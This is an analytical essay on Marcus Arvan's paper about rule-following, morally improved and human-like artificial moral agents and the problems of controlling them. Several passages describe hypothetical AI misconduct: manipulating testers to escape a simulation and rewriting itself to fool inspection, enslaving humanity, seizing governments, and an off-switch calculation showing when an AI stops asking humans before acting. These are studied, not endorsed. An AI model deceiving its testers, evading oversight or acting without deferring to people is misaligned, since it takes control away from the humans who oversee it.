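# Marcus Arvan's "Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem"

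## What does the paper claim, and what are its three kinds of artificial moral agent?

Marcus Arvan is a philosopher at the University of Tampa who works on moral cognition, the study of how people form moral judgments and what moves them to act on them. In two earlier books, he argued that morality grows out of prudence, the long-range pursuit of one's own interests. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) argues that people who want to build a moral artificial intelligence may be aiming at three different things: an AI that follows moral rules without understanding them as humans do, an AI that understands them roughly as humans do but without human failings, or an AI with a moral psychology much like a human being's. Each brings its own problem of control and alignment, and nobody yet knows how to solve any of them. This three-type trilemma is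 a sceptical claim rather than a proof of impossibility. Arvan writes that his arguments against the first type "do not prove" such machines uncontrollable, and that the problems as a whole "may or may not be surmountable".

The paper belongs to machine ethics, the field that aims to ensure that AI systems act morally. The control problem is how to ensure that humans keep control over AI, since an AI outside human control might enslave or exterminate people. The alignment problem is the broader one of how to ensure that an AI's goals and behaviour suitably match human values. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, uses "control problem" both narrowly, for keeping control of a superintelligent system, and more widely, to include value alignment. Arvan separates control from alignment, which is useful because a machine that anybody can switch off may still have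 bad goals.

### A term of art

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral agent. On the weakest view, it only has to be able to conform to moral rules, so a creature that can obey the rule against stealing qualifies even if it obeys only from fear of punishment. Kantians require the ability to rise above one's feelings and act for the sake of the moral law, while others require only altruistic impulses. Many philosophers also think that a moral agent must be morally responsible for at least some of what it does. Responsibility is commonly thought to require that the agent was free to choose the action and was aware of its moral implications, but philosophers disagree about what it takes to meet these conditions. Sceptics about free will think nobody meets the first, humans included, while some of their opponents think a person has enough control if praise and blame can steer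 them towards better choices.

Neither ordinary people nor specialists agree on whether AI can be a moral agent. Arvan cites experiments in which people called the actions of simple AI wrong but blamed only AI that could grasp what others think. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, found that people treat certain real AI systems as moral agents without attributing consciousness or free will to them. *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, a survey of AI ethics scholars, identified five camps, including one that holds that machines cannot moralise and another that holds that they would be superior moral agents.

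Arvan avoids the dispute by using "artificial moral agent" (AMA) as a term of art for whichever machines the field of machine ethics wants to control and align, leaving open whether any of them is really a moral agent. This seems sensible, since we can worry about an autonomous weapon without a theory of free will. But it postpones part of the dispute, because the three types of AMA are distinguished by what a machine understands, and moral understanding was one of the things in dispute.

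### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Arvan starts from an older classification to reach his own types. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor describes ethical impact agents as machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar are one example, because they reduce the need to exploit children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents have general principles that they can adjust or interpret to fit different situations. Moor includes Isaac Asimov's fictional robots in this group, with their three laws about not harming humans, obeying them and protecting themselves. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about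 things) and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

Arvan thinks the problems posed by the first three kinds are fairly clear in outline, even where the solutions are not. His example of an impact agent is a computer with the millennium bug, which misread dates after 1999. Engineers knew before 2000 that they had to keep power grids and other critical systems from failing. Similarly, cash machines and the alarms that warn pilots they are too close to the ground have to work reliably and resist tampering.

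Explicit agents, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, pose harder problems. Controlling them at least involves familiar measures, such as guarding against hacking, keeping a way to shut the weapon down, and knowing in advance what the car will do in a crash. Aligning them is more complicated. One proposal is to survey people around the world about whom a car should save and turn the results into policy through the political process. But the answers differ across cultures, and critics object that other people's preferences should not decide whether someone lives or dies. Alignment must also respect contested distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Arvan grants that these issues are far from resolved, but argues that people know roughly what they are arguing about.

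Arvan thinks people do not share one idea of a full ethical agent. Such a machine would presumably be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with cognitive capacities similar to or greater than a human's, and people who propose to solve "the" control problem for AGI have very different machines in mind. Moor doubted that full ethical agents would arrive in the foreseeable future, if at all, and recommended aiming for explicit agents instead. Arvan, writing after the advances in language models of the early 2020s, thought AGI might be close enough to matter.

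Arvan says it is plausible that only an AGI would have the features of a full ethical agent, but it does not follow that every AGI would have them. His first type seems like one that might not, since it lacks anything like human moral understanding. He also introduces it with Asimov's laws, which Moor gives as an example of explicit agents. The three types are better read as three designs for AGI than as subdivisions of Moor's fourth kind. Reading them this way does not weaken the paper's later arguments.

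### The three types

An Inhuman AMA learns or executes moral rules "without understanding them in anything like the way that we do". Arvan includes in this category the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for an AI whose sole objective is to satisfy human preferences about how our lives go, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue the values humanity would share after long reflection. A Better-Human AMA learns, executes and understands moral rules somewhat as humans do, but its designers have corrected for sources of human moral error such as poor reasoning, selfishness and weakness of will. A Human-Like AMA understands and applies moral values in broadly the way humans do. Arvan expects it to have human-like faults because it has a human-like moral psychology.

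Arvan argues against the first type with a domestic example that can also be applied to the other two. A parent sends a misbehaving child to their room. The child screams and weeps, and someone asks the household AI to stop the parent.

Suppose the AI is an Inhuman AMA, instructed to advance human preferences except those that favour the suffering of others. Its programmers have defined such preferences as behaviour that makes other people show signs of severe distress. Screaming and weeping are such signs, so the AI stops the parent. A different Inhuman AMA, trained on thousands of ratings from people who approved of letting parents discipline their children, would probably leave this parent alone, but it still wouldn't understand why a punishment can be fair.

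A Better-Human AMA knows what punishment is for and that a parent may be justified in imposing it, but it lacks the parent's short temper. It might step in if it concludes that this parent is acting out of irritation, or stay out if it concludes that half an hour alone will do the child good. Its decision depends largely on what its designers counted as an error. If they regarded a parent's special concern for their own child as mere bias, the AI may overrule many parents.

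A Human-Like AMA would judge the situation much as a babysitter might, and would usually let the parent handle it. But it could also misjudge the situation, side with the child because the child is nicer to it, or keep quiet to avoid an argument. If it interferes and the parent responds by switching it off, this raises the question of whether the parent has wronged the AMA.

Arvan uses "the New Control Problem" only for the difficulty with Human-Like AMAs, not for the whole trilemma. The problem is how to ensure that humans and these machines have only as much control over each other as is just, so that neither side enslaves the other or wipes it out. Arvan worries that Inhuman AMAs will act inhumanely. With Better-Human AMAs, he worries that correcting some moral faults will magnify others.

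The three types differ in how the AI understands morality, not in how flexible it is. The AI that learned from ratings is flexible but still Inhuman, and a Human-Like AMA could be as rigid as some humans are.

### From two options to three

Arvan presented an earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, in a talk at the University of British Columbia in September 2021. In the abstract (Arvan 2021), he described only two ways to build an ethical machine. "Artificial Moral Slaves" were non-sentient machines that execute moral rules without understanding them as humans do, while true artificial moral agents were sentient machines that do understand them. He argued that the slaves could not be expected to escape the moral-semantic trilemma, his 2018 claim that AI will interpret moral terms too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. The true agents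 raised the New Control Problem, which was then only the question of what gives humans the moral right to invasively control sentient, morally responsible machines.

An obvious reply to the two-option version is that a sensible engineer would build neither, and would instead build a machine that understands morality but isn't selfish. The Better-Human type is such a machine, so including it lets Arvan answer this reply.

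Arvan also changed how he treats sentience, which in the talk was part of what separated the two options. The paper's definitions mention only understanding and moral psychology, and Arvan infers that Human-Like AMAs are "plausibly" conscious. He now asks about control in both directions, because Human-Like AMAs might abuse power over humans as readily as humans might abuse power over them. The talk's abstract ended with a warning that a world with ethical machines might be "a practical impossibility", but the paper ends more mildly, with a call for more work.

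### Reception, and whether there are only three

Arvan published the finished paper on 28 December 2022 in a special issue of the journal *Humana.Mente* on agency and responsibility. The issue's editor, the philosopher Oisín Deery, invited the contributions, which were then anonymously peer reviewed. Deery (2022), in *Introduction*, outlines the paper accurately but overstates two of its claims. He reports Arvan as thinking that the problems of the first type "can't be solved", but Arvan says only that nobody has adequately resolved them. Deery also writes that Better-Human agents would probably amplify the moral errors humans are already prone to, whereas Arvan makes the more specific claim that correcting some errors carries a serious risk of magnifying others.

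No one appears to have published a reply devoted to the paper. Philosophers still work on the same questions, sometimes also starting from Moor's work, but they have not taken up Arvan's classification, so any test of it has to draw on related work.

Arvan never says outright that his three types exhaust the possibilities, but he argues as if they did. After criticizing the first two, he introduces the Human-Like AMA as the "one final option". But if there is a fourth, a developer can accept everything he says about the three and build that one instead.

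The three definitions broadly cover AI designed to handle moral rules. Even a machine with an alien understanding of right and wrong would count as Inhuman, since the definition requires only that its understanding be unlike a human's. But the definitions leave out an AI that nobody programs with morality and that people keep safe by limiting what it can do and making the moral decisions themselves. Such an AI is an AMA in Arvan's stipulated sense, because people want to control it, yet it fits none of the three definitions. Arvan could reply that a superintelligence would talk or trick its way out of such limits, and he says much the same about AI in test environments. That would be an argument against this fourth option, but the classification alone does not provide it.

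The types are not clearly separate either. Understanding morality "somewhat like we do" and "in broadly the same way" differ by degree, and some of Arvan's examples could fit under another type. He discusses the philosopher Steve Petersen's proposal under Better-Human AMAs. Petersen proposes giving an AI an assortment of simple goals, like those humans have, and letting it blend them by reasoning. Without the added corrections, that looks like a Human-Like design. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor's call for a machine analogue of "embodied human virtue" appears under Human-Like AMAs, although a virtuous agent is better than most humans. Moor, by contrast, said explicitly that one machine could belong to more than one of his kinds.

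The vague boundaries between types may do harm, because it is doubtful that each problem is tied to its own type. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, consider a future system without consciousness that could pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh competing principles and decide well across a rich range of new cases. They think it might count as a limited moral agent, but that nobody would owe it moral duties because it would lack consciousness. If such a system could reason about morality in a human-like way, it would be a Human-Like AMA that nobody could wrong, and half of the New Control Problem would disappear.

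Other recent work, by contrast, suggests that a developer who avoids Human-Like AMAs may still face the question of how much control over a machine is just. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) set sentience aside and approach personhood through two capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls singled out: a sense of justice and a conception of the good. A Better-Human AMA would have something like the first almost by design and might well have the second. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues more broadly that aligning the highly capable successors of current deep-learning systems would probably wrong them in many ways if they have moral interests, and that a non-negligible chance of such interests is enough to require a justification. Neither claim depends on the systems having a human-like moral psychology.

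## Why does Arvan expect rule-following and morally improved AI to go wrong?

Arvan's case against Inhuman AMAs starts from the problem that a machine following a moral rule has to interpret terms such as "harm" and "respect", which can mean many things. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan (2018) argues that programmers have three ways to handle this and that all three go wrong.

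### The moral-semantic trilemma

Programmers can give a robot one strict interpretation of a moral principle. For example, they might interpret Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means as a ban on physically harming anyone who isn't already harming someone else. A robot that obeyed this ban could not drag a person off an unsafe bridge if doing so would bruise them. Arvan thinks adding exceptions doesn't help much, because people disagree about what the exceptions are, and because values such as friendship and kindness are hard to write down as rules at all.

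Alternatively, programmers can let the machine choose among several interpretations. Arvan's example is VIKI, the computer in the 2004 film *I, Robot*. A law forbids robots to let a human being come to harm through inaction, and VIKI reinterprets it as a duty to protect humanity as a whole. Since free people start wars, VIKI decides to enslave them. Programmers could rule out that interpretation, but Arvan thinks this brings back the problem with strict rules. He imagines a repeat of the Cuban Missile Crisis that will kill everyone on Earth unless an AI temporarily enslaves humanity, and he would argue that the AI is morally required to do it. He thinks nobody knows how to build a machine that would enslave humanity only when it was justified.

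The remaining approach is to let the machine learn its own interpretation from how people behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users and was producing racist and genocidal statements within 24 hours. One could object that Microsoft built Tay to imitate conversation, not to be moral, and that some users deliberately fed it abuse. Arvan answers that bad targets and bad data are how machine learning goes wrong, and that programmers often can't see the fault beforehand. In 2018 he proposed a solution: have AI negotiate the meaning of moral terms with people, as people do with each other.

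### Russell's preference machine

Stuart Russell's preference-satisfying machine seems to avoid the trilemma, since it contains no list of moral rules. It starts out uncertain about people's preferences, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell calls such a machine "provably beneficial".

Arvan objects that human behaviour includes wars and genocides as well as efforts to prevent them, so a machine that inferred preferences from behaviour would both want and not want these things. This doesn't seem to follow. If one person wants a war and another doesn't, the machine faces a conflict between two people's preferences, which it can weigh against each other, not a contradiction in its own goal. But some people enjoy the suffering of others, and a machine that weighed every preference would have to count theirs.

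Russell therefore adds that the machine should ignore any positive weight that people give to others' suffering. To do this, the machine must decide what counts as such a preference, and Arvan applies the trilemma to that decision. The household AI that stopped a parent from punishing a child relied on signs of severe distress. By that standard, it would also free imprisoned criminals and try to stop the Normandy landings. If programmers tell it to minimise total suffering instead, it may leave the prisons and the Allies alone but conclude that people would suffer least if it enslaved them.

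Russell's amendment is about what people want, so neither definition quite matches it. The soldiers who landed in Normandy caused great distress but didn't want it for its own sake. A narrower version of Arvan's point still holds, though. Many people want a murderer to suffer because they think the murderer deserves it, and that is a preference for another person's suffering. Some philosophers regard this preference as a demand of justice, and others regard it as cruelty. Applying the amendment literally means treating it as cruelty, and people who believe in retribution may not find the machine beneficial.

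Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a machine would act on what people would want after long reflection, not what they want now. Arvan doubts that there is a single answer, since reflection has so far produced Kantians, utilitarians and Aristotelians. If reflection did lead everyone to the same place, it might lead them to utilitarianism, and the machine might again decide that enslaving people does the most good. Disagreement is the less serious problem, because Yudkowsky's original 2004 description has the machine act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which should leave it with little to do when they don't. The possibility that people would agree on something repugnant is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows in advance what they would conclude.

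### Good behaviour in tests

An obvious response is to have people teach the machine which suffering is justified. Arvan considers three methods. People can score an AI's decisions, and developers can adjust it to do better. Two AIs can debate a moral question while a human judge picks the winner. In reward modelling, an AI learns from human feedback in a virtual environment.

Arvan gives three reasons for doubting that these methods are enough. One is that deep learning is opaque, so developers can't be sure what an AI has learned. Another comes from the philosopher Julia Annas, who argues that nobody can reduce virtue to a technical manual, because every situation involves different people with different histories. Annas's point seems weak here because it counts against writing moral rules down, and developers train AI on examples largely to avoid writing such rules.

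Arvan's main reason is that an AI that behaves well in a test may not behave well in the world, because an experiment only shows what happens under its own conditions. He compares the AI to a child who behaves well while parents and teachers are watching and then leaves for college. He calls good visible behaviour "outer alignment" and distinguishes it from "internal alignment", where the AI's real goals also match our values.

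An example in Arvan's 2018 paper shows how misleading a test score can be. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth, a program that agreed with five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions, and they counted this as passing an ethical version of the Turing test. But the questions were easy, such as what to do about a bale of hay in the driver's lane. Arvan also points out that counting agreements ignores how serious the disagreements are. VIKI, the AI in the film *I, Robot*, agrees with people almost all the time, but one of its few disagreements is its decision to enslave them.

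In 2022 Arvan goes further by imagining that Russell's machine learns in a simulation to let virtual parents discipline virtual children. The machine can't do much about the real climate from inside a simulation, so it may conclude that it has to get out, and may manipulate its testers into releasing it. Arvan argues that researchers may not be able to catch this by inspecting what the network has learned, because a superintelligent AI would know about their methods and could rewrite itself to mislead them.

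Any learning system can do badly in unfamiliar conditions, but to deceive its testers, an AI must also recognise that it is in a test, have a goal that the test frustrates and be able to hide that goal. Arvan supported the claim about deception mainly with the films *Terminator 3* and *Ex Machina*, although researchers have since run experiments on it. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the machine really wants to satisfy human preferences. In that case, it should deceive people only if it believes that they would, on the whole, prefer the result.

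### Would people choose a simulated life?

Arvan therefore needs a reason to think that human preferences could favour something like enslavement. He finds one in a 2010 study by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, which reverses Robert Nozick's thought experiment about whether people would plug into an "experience machine" that could give them any experiences they wanted. De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that their brains had been plugged into such a machine all along, by mistake. They could stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real lives. In the only result that Arvan reports, the stranger told the students that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and just 13% wanted to leave.

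The results were very different in the other conditions. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, and 50% did when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In a fourth version, the stranger warned that life outside was "not at all like" the one they knew. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, reports that 59% then chose to stay, so about 41% would have left. The groups were also small, and Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, notes that the prison figure represents three people out of 24.

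These results support Arvan's more modest claim that many people weigh how good a life is against whether it is real. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reads them this way, since 87% chose to stay in the simulation when the alternative was prison, but only half did when it was Monaco. The results don't show that most people would want to move into a simulation. When Weijers put a version of Nozick's original question to 79 students, 66 preferred reality. De Brigard thought his participants were attached to the life they already had, whether or not it was real, which is a form of status quo bias. If he is right, his study counts against Arvan, because the people whose preferences the AI would be satisfying already live in the real world.

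People also seem to value reality when happiness isn't at stake. Rowland asked 81 people to choose for a stranger between a real life and an equally happy simulated one, and 73 chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* faults this survey for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, although only one of the 73 said in their written explanation that it made no difference.

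A later survey supports Arvan's argument better than the one he cites. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 people about a permanent place in a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, and 42% said that accepting it would be best for them. Another 101 people read a version in which all their friends and family had decided to enter machines of their own, and 68% of them said they should accept. An AI that moved everybody at once would create a similar situation. But these people were choosing for themselves, and somebody who wants to enter a machine can still object if an AI puts them there without asking. Russell's machine is supposed to count that objection as a preference too.

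### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had already studied whether such a machine would ask first. They modelled a robot that aims to satisfy a person's preferences but isn't sure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Arvan mentions the machine's uncertainty when he describes Russell's proposal, but he doesn't consider how it would change the machine's behaviour.

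Suppose an AI is considering a drastic act, such as moving everyone into a simulation. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the act is worth +10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Its options compare as follows:

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Asking a human who judges perfectly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the AI asks, and the extra 4 comes entirely from the chance that the human will block a bad act. The AI also has no motive to manipulate the human into saying yes, because the answer would then carry no information and asking would be worth only 2 again.

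People don't judge perfectly. If they block every bad act but also block 80% of the good ones, perhaps out of fear or habit, asking is worth only 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, and the AI acts on its own. At these odds, it will keep asking as long as people block fewer than two-thirds of the good acts. The more confident the AI is, the fewer human errors it takes for it to stop asking. If it is 95% confident that the act is good, acting is worth 9 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9.5. If people wrongly block just 10% of good acts, asking is worth 8.55, so the AI acts without asking.

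Arvan's scenario therefore works only if the AI trusts its own judgment more than people's. VIKI does, and a superintelligence might have good reason to think that people are poor judges of what they want. But the goal of satisfying people's preferences doesn't by itself make an AI distrust them, so Arvan needs a further argument. The calculation also assumes that training has given the AI the intended goal. If it has learned some other goal, it may have no reason to care what people would approve of. This makes Arvan's argument about tests a more serious threat to Russell's proposal than his argument about enslavement.

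### Blended goals and overcorrection

Better-Human AMAs are supposed to have the understanding that Inhuman ones lack. Arvan's main example is Steve Petersen's "blended goal" agent, which would start with many simple goals and combine them by reasoning. People seem to combine their desires for survival, comfort and enjoyment into one general aim, which Aristotle called happiness, and Petersen hopes an AI with similar starting goals would arrive at a similar aim. He suggests it could do so through reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

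Arvan objects that there are always many ways to make a set of goals coherent, and some of them are monstrous. Hitler gave a long and broadly coherent argument for his genocidal beliefs in *Mein Kampf*, and Adolf Eichmann invoked Kant's categorical imperative in support of obeying Hitler's commands. Petersen could reply that he relies on human-like starting goals as well as coherence, and that most people with such goals don't become fascists. But Arvan's objection only requires that some do, because even one powerful AI that reasoned like Eichmann would be dangerous.

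Designers would also have to remove sources of error such as hatred, selfishness and weakness of will, but Arvan thinks this risks overcorrecting. A zealot with too much conscience can do just as much harm as a psychopath, whom we usually think of as having none. His example is Thanos, the villain of *Avengers: Infinity War*, who kills half of all life in the universe so that the rest can live sustainably. Thanos thinks everyone else is too selfish or weak-willed to do what morality requires, and he dismisses their objections as partiality towards those now living. Arvan adds that some real philosophers accept conclusions that most people find repugnant. For example, Derek Parfit showed that a few plausible premises imply that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one of very happy people, and some philosophers accept this conclusion.

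Arvan conflates two claims here. The first is that correcting one error can magnify others. This claim is about moral psychology and could be true even if everybody agreed about ethics. Selfishness, pity and weakness of will sometimes stop people from acting on terrible principles, so removing these traits is safe only if the principles are good. Heinrich Himmler, for example, would have been a better man if his will had been weaker. He acknowledged that his men might feel sympathy for their victims and urged them to carry on regardless, a case the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974).

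Arvan also claims that people disagree about what a better human would be. Some utilitarians think a better human would be wholly impartial, while libertarians such as Nozick think a better human would never sacrifice anyone for the greater good. An AI could therefore lack every flaw its designers had in mind, acquire no new ones, and still seem fanatical to many people. Better-Human AMAs share this problem with Russell's machine, which has to weigh some people's preferences against others' even though people disagree about how to do that.

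Designers could address the risk of magnified errors by making small corrections, watching the results and balancing several values. Thanos is dangerous because he combines selflessness with devotion to a single goal, whereas Petersen's agents are designed to have many goals. Disagreement about values requires something more like politics. An AI might correct only what almost everyone regards as an error, such as bad logic, and avoid drastic action on contested questions. This would leave many human failings uncorrected, but it would avoid the worst outcomes Arvan fears.

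Some of Arvan's argument rests on film characters such as Thanos and VIKI. A film can make a line of reasoning vivid and show that it is conceivable, but it is poor evidence of what a machine would probably do, because a screenwriter decides where the reasoning leads. The arguments about strict definitions, test conditions and moral disagreement don't depend on films, but the claim that Inhuman AMAs are likely to enslave people has much less support without them. Arvan also mentions Lenin, Mao and Pol Pot when discussing overcorrection, but he says only that their tyranny might be explained by moral zeal or by selfishness.

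### Where today's language models fall

The large language models of 2026 don't fit neatly into either type. They learn from human text and then from feedback on their answers, and their developers can't fully tell what they have learned. In this respect they resemble the Inhuman AMA that learned from ratings. But they don't make the crude mistakes that Arvan attributes to a machine with a strict definition of suffering. A current model can explain why sending a child to their room isn't cruelty and why the Allies were justified in fighting. These models have a good deal of moral understanding if that means the ability to apply moral concepts sensibly to new cases, though they may have none if it also requires feelings.

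Developers are aiming for something closer to the Better-Human type. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and character it wants Claude to have and is used in training. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules. It wants Claude to correct an ordinary human failing by being more honest than most people, to the point of not telling white lies. But it also sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

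Anthropic's approach partly answers the moral-semantic trilemma. Arvan treats strict, flexible and learned interpretation as alternatives, but Anthropic combines them. It uses strict rules for a few potentially catastrophic cases and flexible judgment for the rest, and it trains Claude to apply both. An absolute rule may still sometimes forbid the right act, as Arvan argues with his nuclear crisis example. Anthropic concedes this and accepts it for the sake of reliability.

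Anthropic's constitution also responds to the Thanos example. It says that if Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with basic values most people share, Claude should treat this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. This should make zealotry less likely, but it could also make Claude slow to act on a moral truth that most people reject, as most people in some societies once rejected the case against slavery. The constitution also only describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Arvan's question about Russell's machine therefore applies to Claude too, since we can still ask whether it has acquired those values and would keep them in situations unlike those in its training and tests.

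## What is the New Control Problem, and can it be solved?

If machines without moral understanding are dangerous, and people can't agree on what a morally better human would be, a developer might try to build a machine whose moral psychology resembles ours. Arvan takes the case for this mainly from other philosophers. Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor argue that AI operating freely in the world is unlikely to be safe without some machine version of human virtue. Such a machine would have to invent new moral solutions, negotiate them with others, criticise its own moral outlook, notice moral considerations nobody has yet classified, and judge a complicated situation as a whole.

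Arvan says that this is basically everything humans do, and he wonders how developers could ensure that an AI does it well. An AI that invents moral solutions may invent bad ones. He finds more practical guidance in Peter Railton's suggestion to model AI on the way children learn. According to Railton, infants start out trusting and cooperative. They imitate the people around them, and rewards and punishments teach them to see things from other people's points of view. They then learn concepts such as intention and fairness. Developers wouldn't have to define harm for an AI that learned this way.

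Arvan also includes here his own prudential theory of morality and his 2018 proposal for AI that negotiates moral terms with people. The New Control Problem is therefore partly an objection to a solution he offered four years earlier.

### The argument

Arvan's argument has six steps:

1. A Human-Like AMA would share human moral failings, such as selfishness and weakness of will.
2. It might have far greater mental and physical abilities than humans.
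3. It would plausibly be a conscious person, with a claim to much the same moral consideration as a human being.
4. If people leave it unrestrained, it will be tempted to use its advantages to take over governments or even exterminate us.
5. If people restrain it with a kill switch or controls on its motives, they can harm it but it can't harm them, and they will be tempted to abuse that power.
6. Avoiding both outcomes requires an arrangement that gives each side only a just amount of control over the other, and nobody knows how to create one.

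For the first step, Arvan cites the psychologist Daniel Batson, who found that people tend to act on self-interest when they think it conflicts with their moral principles. For the second, he points to chess engines and to IBM's Watson, which beat the best *Jeopardy!* players. Winning a quiz show poses little threat, and the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives a better example: in April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

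The fifth step combines two complaints. One is that people will abuse the power that a kill switch gives them. Laws could limit such abuse, as they do for prison guards and surgeons, who also have great power over others. A country might, for example, require a court order before anyone switched off an AMA. The other complaint is that the restraint is itself unjust, because we don't fit kill switches to each other. Since a state can already use deadly force against its citizens, Arvan's objection has to be that AMAs would face a special threat that humans don't. If we stopped them from even objecting to it, he says, we would make them "thought-slaves".

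Arvan cites Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) as evidence that people might go this far. But Bryson argues that we should build robots only as tools and avoid making machines we would owe anything to, which is very different from proposing to enslave persons. The history of human slavery supports Arvan's worry much better.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) used the same phrase for a different problem in *A new control problem?*, which asks when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good, whether or not the robots are persons. When Elon Musk presented the humanoid Tesla Bot in 2021, he promised that people would be able to outrun and overpower it. Nyholm thinks that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want full control over it, because this at least symbolises control over a person. He regards control over AI as good when it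 amounts to a form of self-control. Arvan, however, is concerned with actual persons, and with their control over us as well as ours over them.

Nyholm's account of control is still useful for Arvan's problem because it allows for many possibilities between total control and none. He distinguishes between having a thing follow our wishes, understanding it, monitoring it, intervening in what it does, and being able to change or stop it, each of which comes in degrees. People could, for example, keep the power to monitor and stop an AMA but give up the power to rewrite its values.

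### Would a human-like machine be a person?

Arvan moves quickly from a human-like moral psychology to consciousness and rights, but *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives a reason for caution. On Semler's account, a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why things are right or wrong. Semler argues that a being could do all this without phenomenal consciousness, that is, without there being anything it is like to be that being.

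Pain is a difficult case for this view. Semler thinks that an agent that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, and that this would be enough for it to know its obligations. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. A critic can reply that we understand this because we have felt some pain ourselves. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim is partly speculative, but asks critics to explain what that small amount of felt experience adds.

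Whether such an agent would be a Human-Like AMA depends on what a human-like moral psychology is. If it only requires states that function like guilt and sympathy, a machine without consciousness could have one. If the machine must actually feel guilt, then every Human-Like AMA is conscious by definition, but a developer can build the unfeeling version instead. The old problem of keeping humans in control would then remain, since an unfeeling machine can also seize power.

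Semler also suggests that an agent without consciousness might have fewer selfish desires, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. That would weaken Arvan's first step as well as his third. But an AI can still come into conflict with people over an unselfish goal.

Developers can't rely on this way out, partly because consciousness may not be the only basis for rights, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of personhood suggests. Developers also have no reliable test of whether a machine is conscious, and they may not want to know. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses Emma, an emulated human brain and so about as human-like as an AI could be. Making an early emulation safe and useful would take intensive monitoring and repeated corrections, and Emma's developers would have an incentive to keep her from appearing to suffer, whether or not she did.

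### The circumstances of justice

Arvan argues that any solution would have to establish "circumstances of justice" between humans and AMAs. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when Hume argued in *Of Justice* that rules of justice, by which he mostly meant rules about property, exist only because they are useful. If nature gave us everything we wanted, nobody would need property, just as nobody now needs to own the air. If we all cared about strangers as much as ourselves, we wouldn't need contracts. And after a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owns it. Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are limited but work can produce more of them, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of being fair.

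In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) largely follows Hume. He describes the circumstances of justice as the normal conditions that make human cooperation possible and necessary. People live in the same territory at the same time, resources are moderately scarce, and everyone is vulnerable to attack. Their powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. They have similar or complementary needs but different plans for their lives, and their knowledge and judgment are limited.

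Arvan puts most weight on similar powers. He argues that tyrants tend to fall in the long run because no tyrant is too powerful for other people to overthrow. Similar powers don't guarantee justice, but he thinks that without them we couldn't even secure freedom from slavery and extermination. The stronger side could dominate the weaker one forever, and would have a motive to do so, if only to prevent the weaker side from one day doing the same.

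Rawls gives the condition of similar powers less weight. When he states the circumstances of justice briefly, he mentions only conflicting claims under moderate scarcity. Arvan also quotes him as requiring similar needs but omits the alternative of complementary needs. The omission matters for AI because a machine that needs electricity and a person who needs medicine may each have something to offer the other.

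Hume seems to support Arvan more strongly. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says we would have to treat them gently out of humanity, but "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice". *Hume on Resentment* interprets him as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape the conventions that give rise to duties of justice.

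However, Hume says that justice wouldn't apply to these creatures, whereas Arvan needs justice to apply but be impossible to achieve. On Hume's view, no amount of control over a powerless AMA would be unjust, though some of it might be cruel, and a superintelligent AMA would do us no injustice by taking everything we own. Arvan can't accept this, because he thinks that AMAs would have rights as persons, however weak they were. He can borrow only the psychological point that people often don't restrain themselves when their victims can't retaliate.

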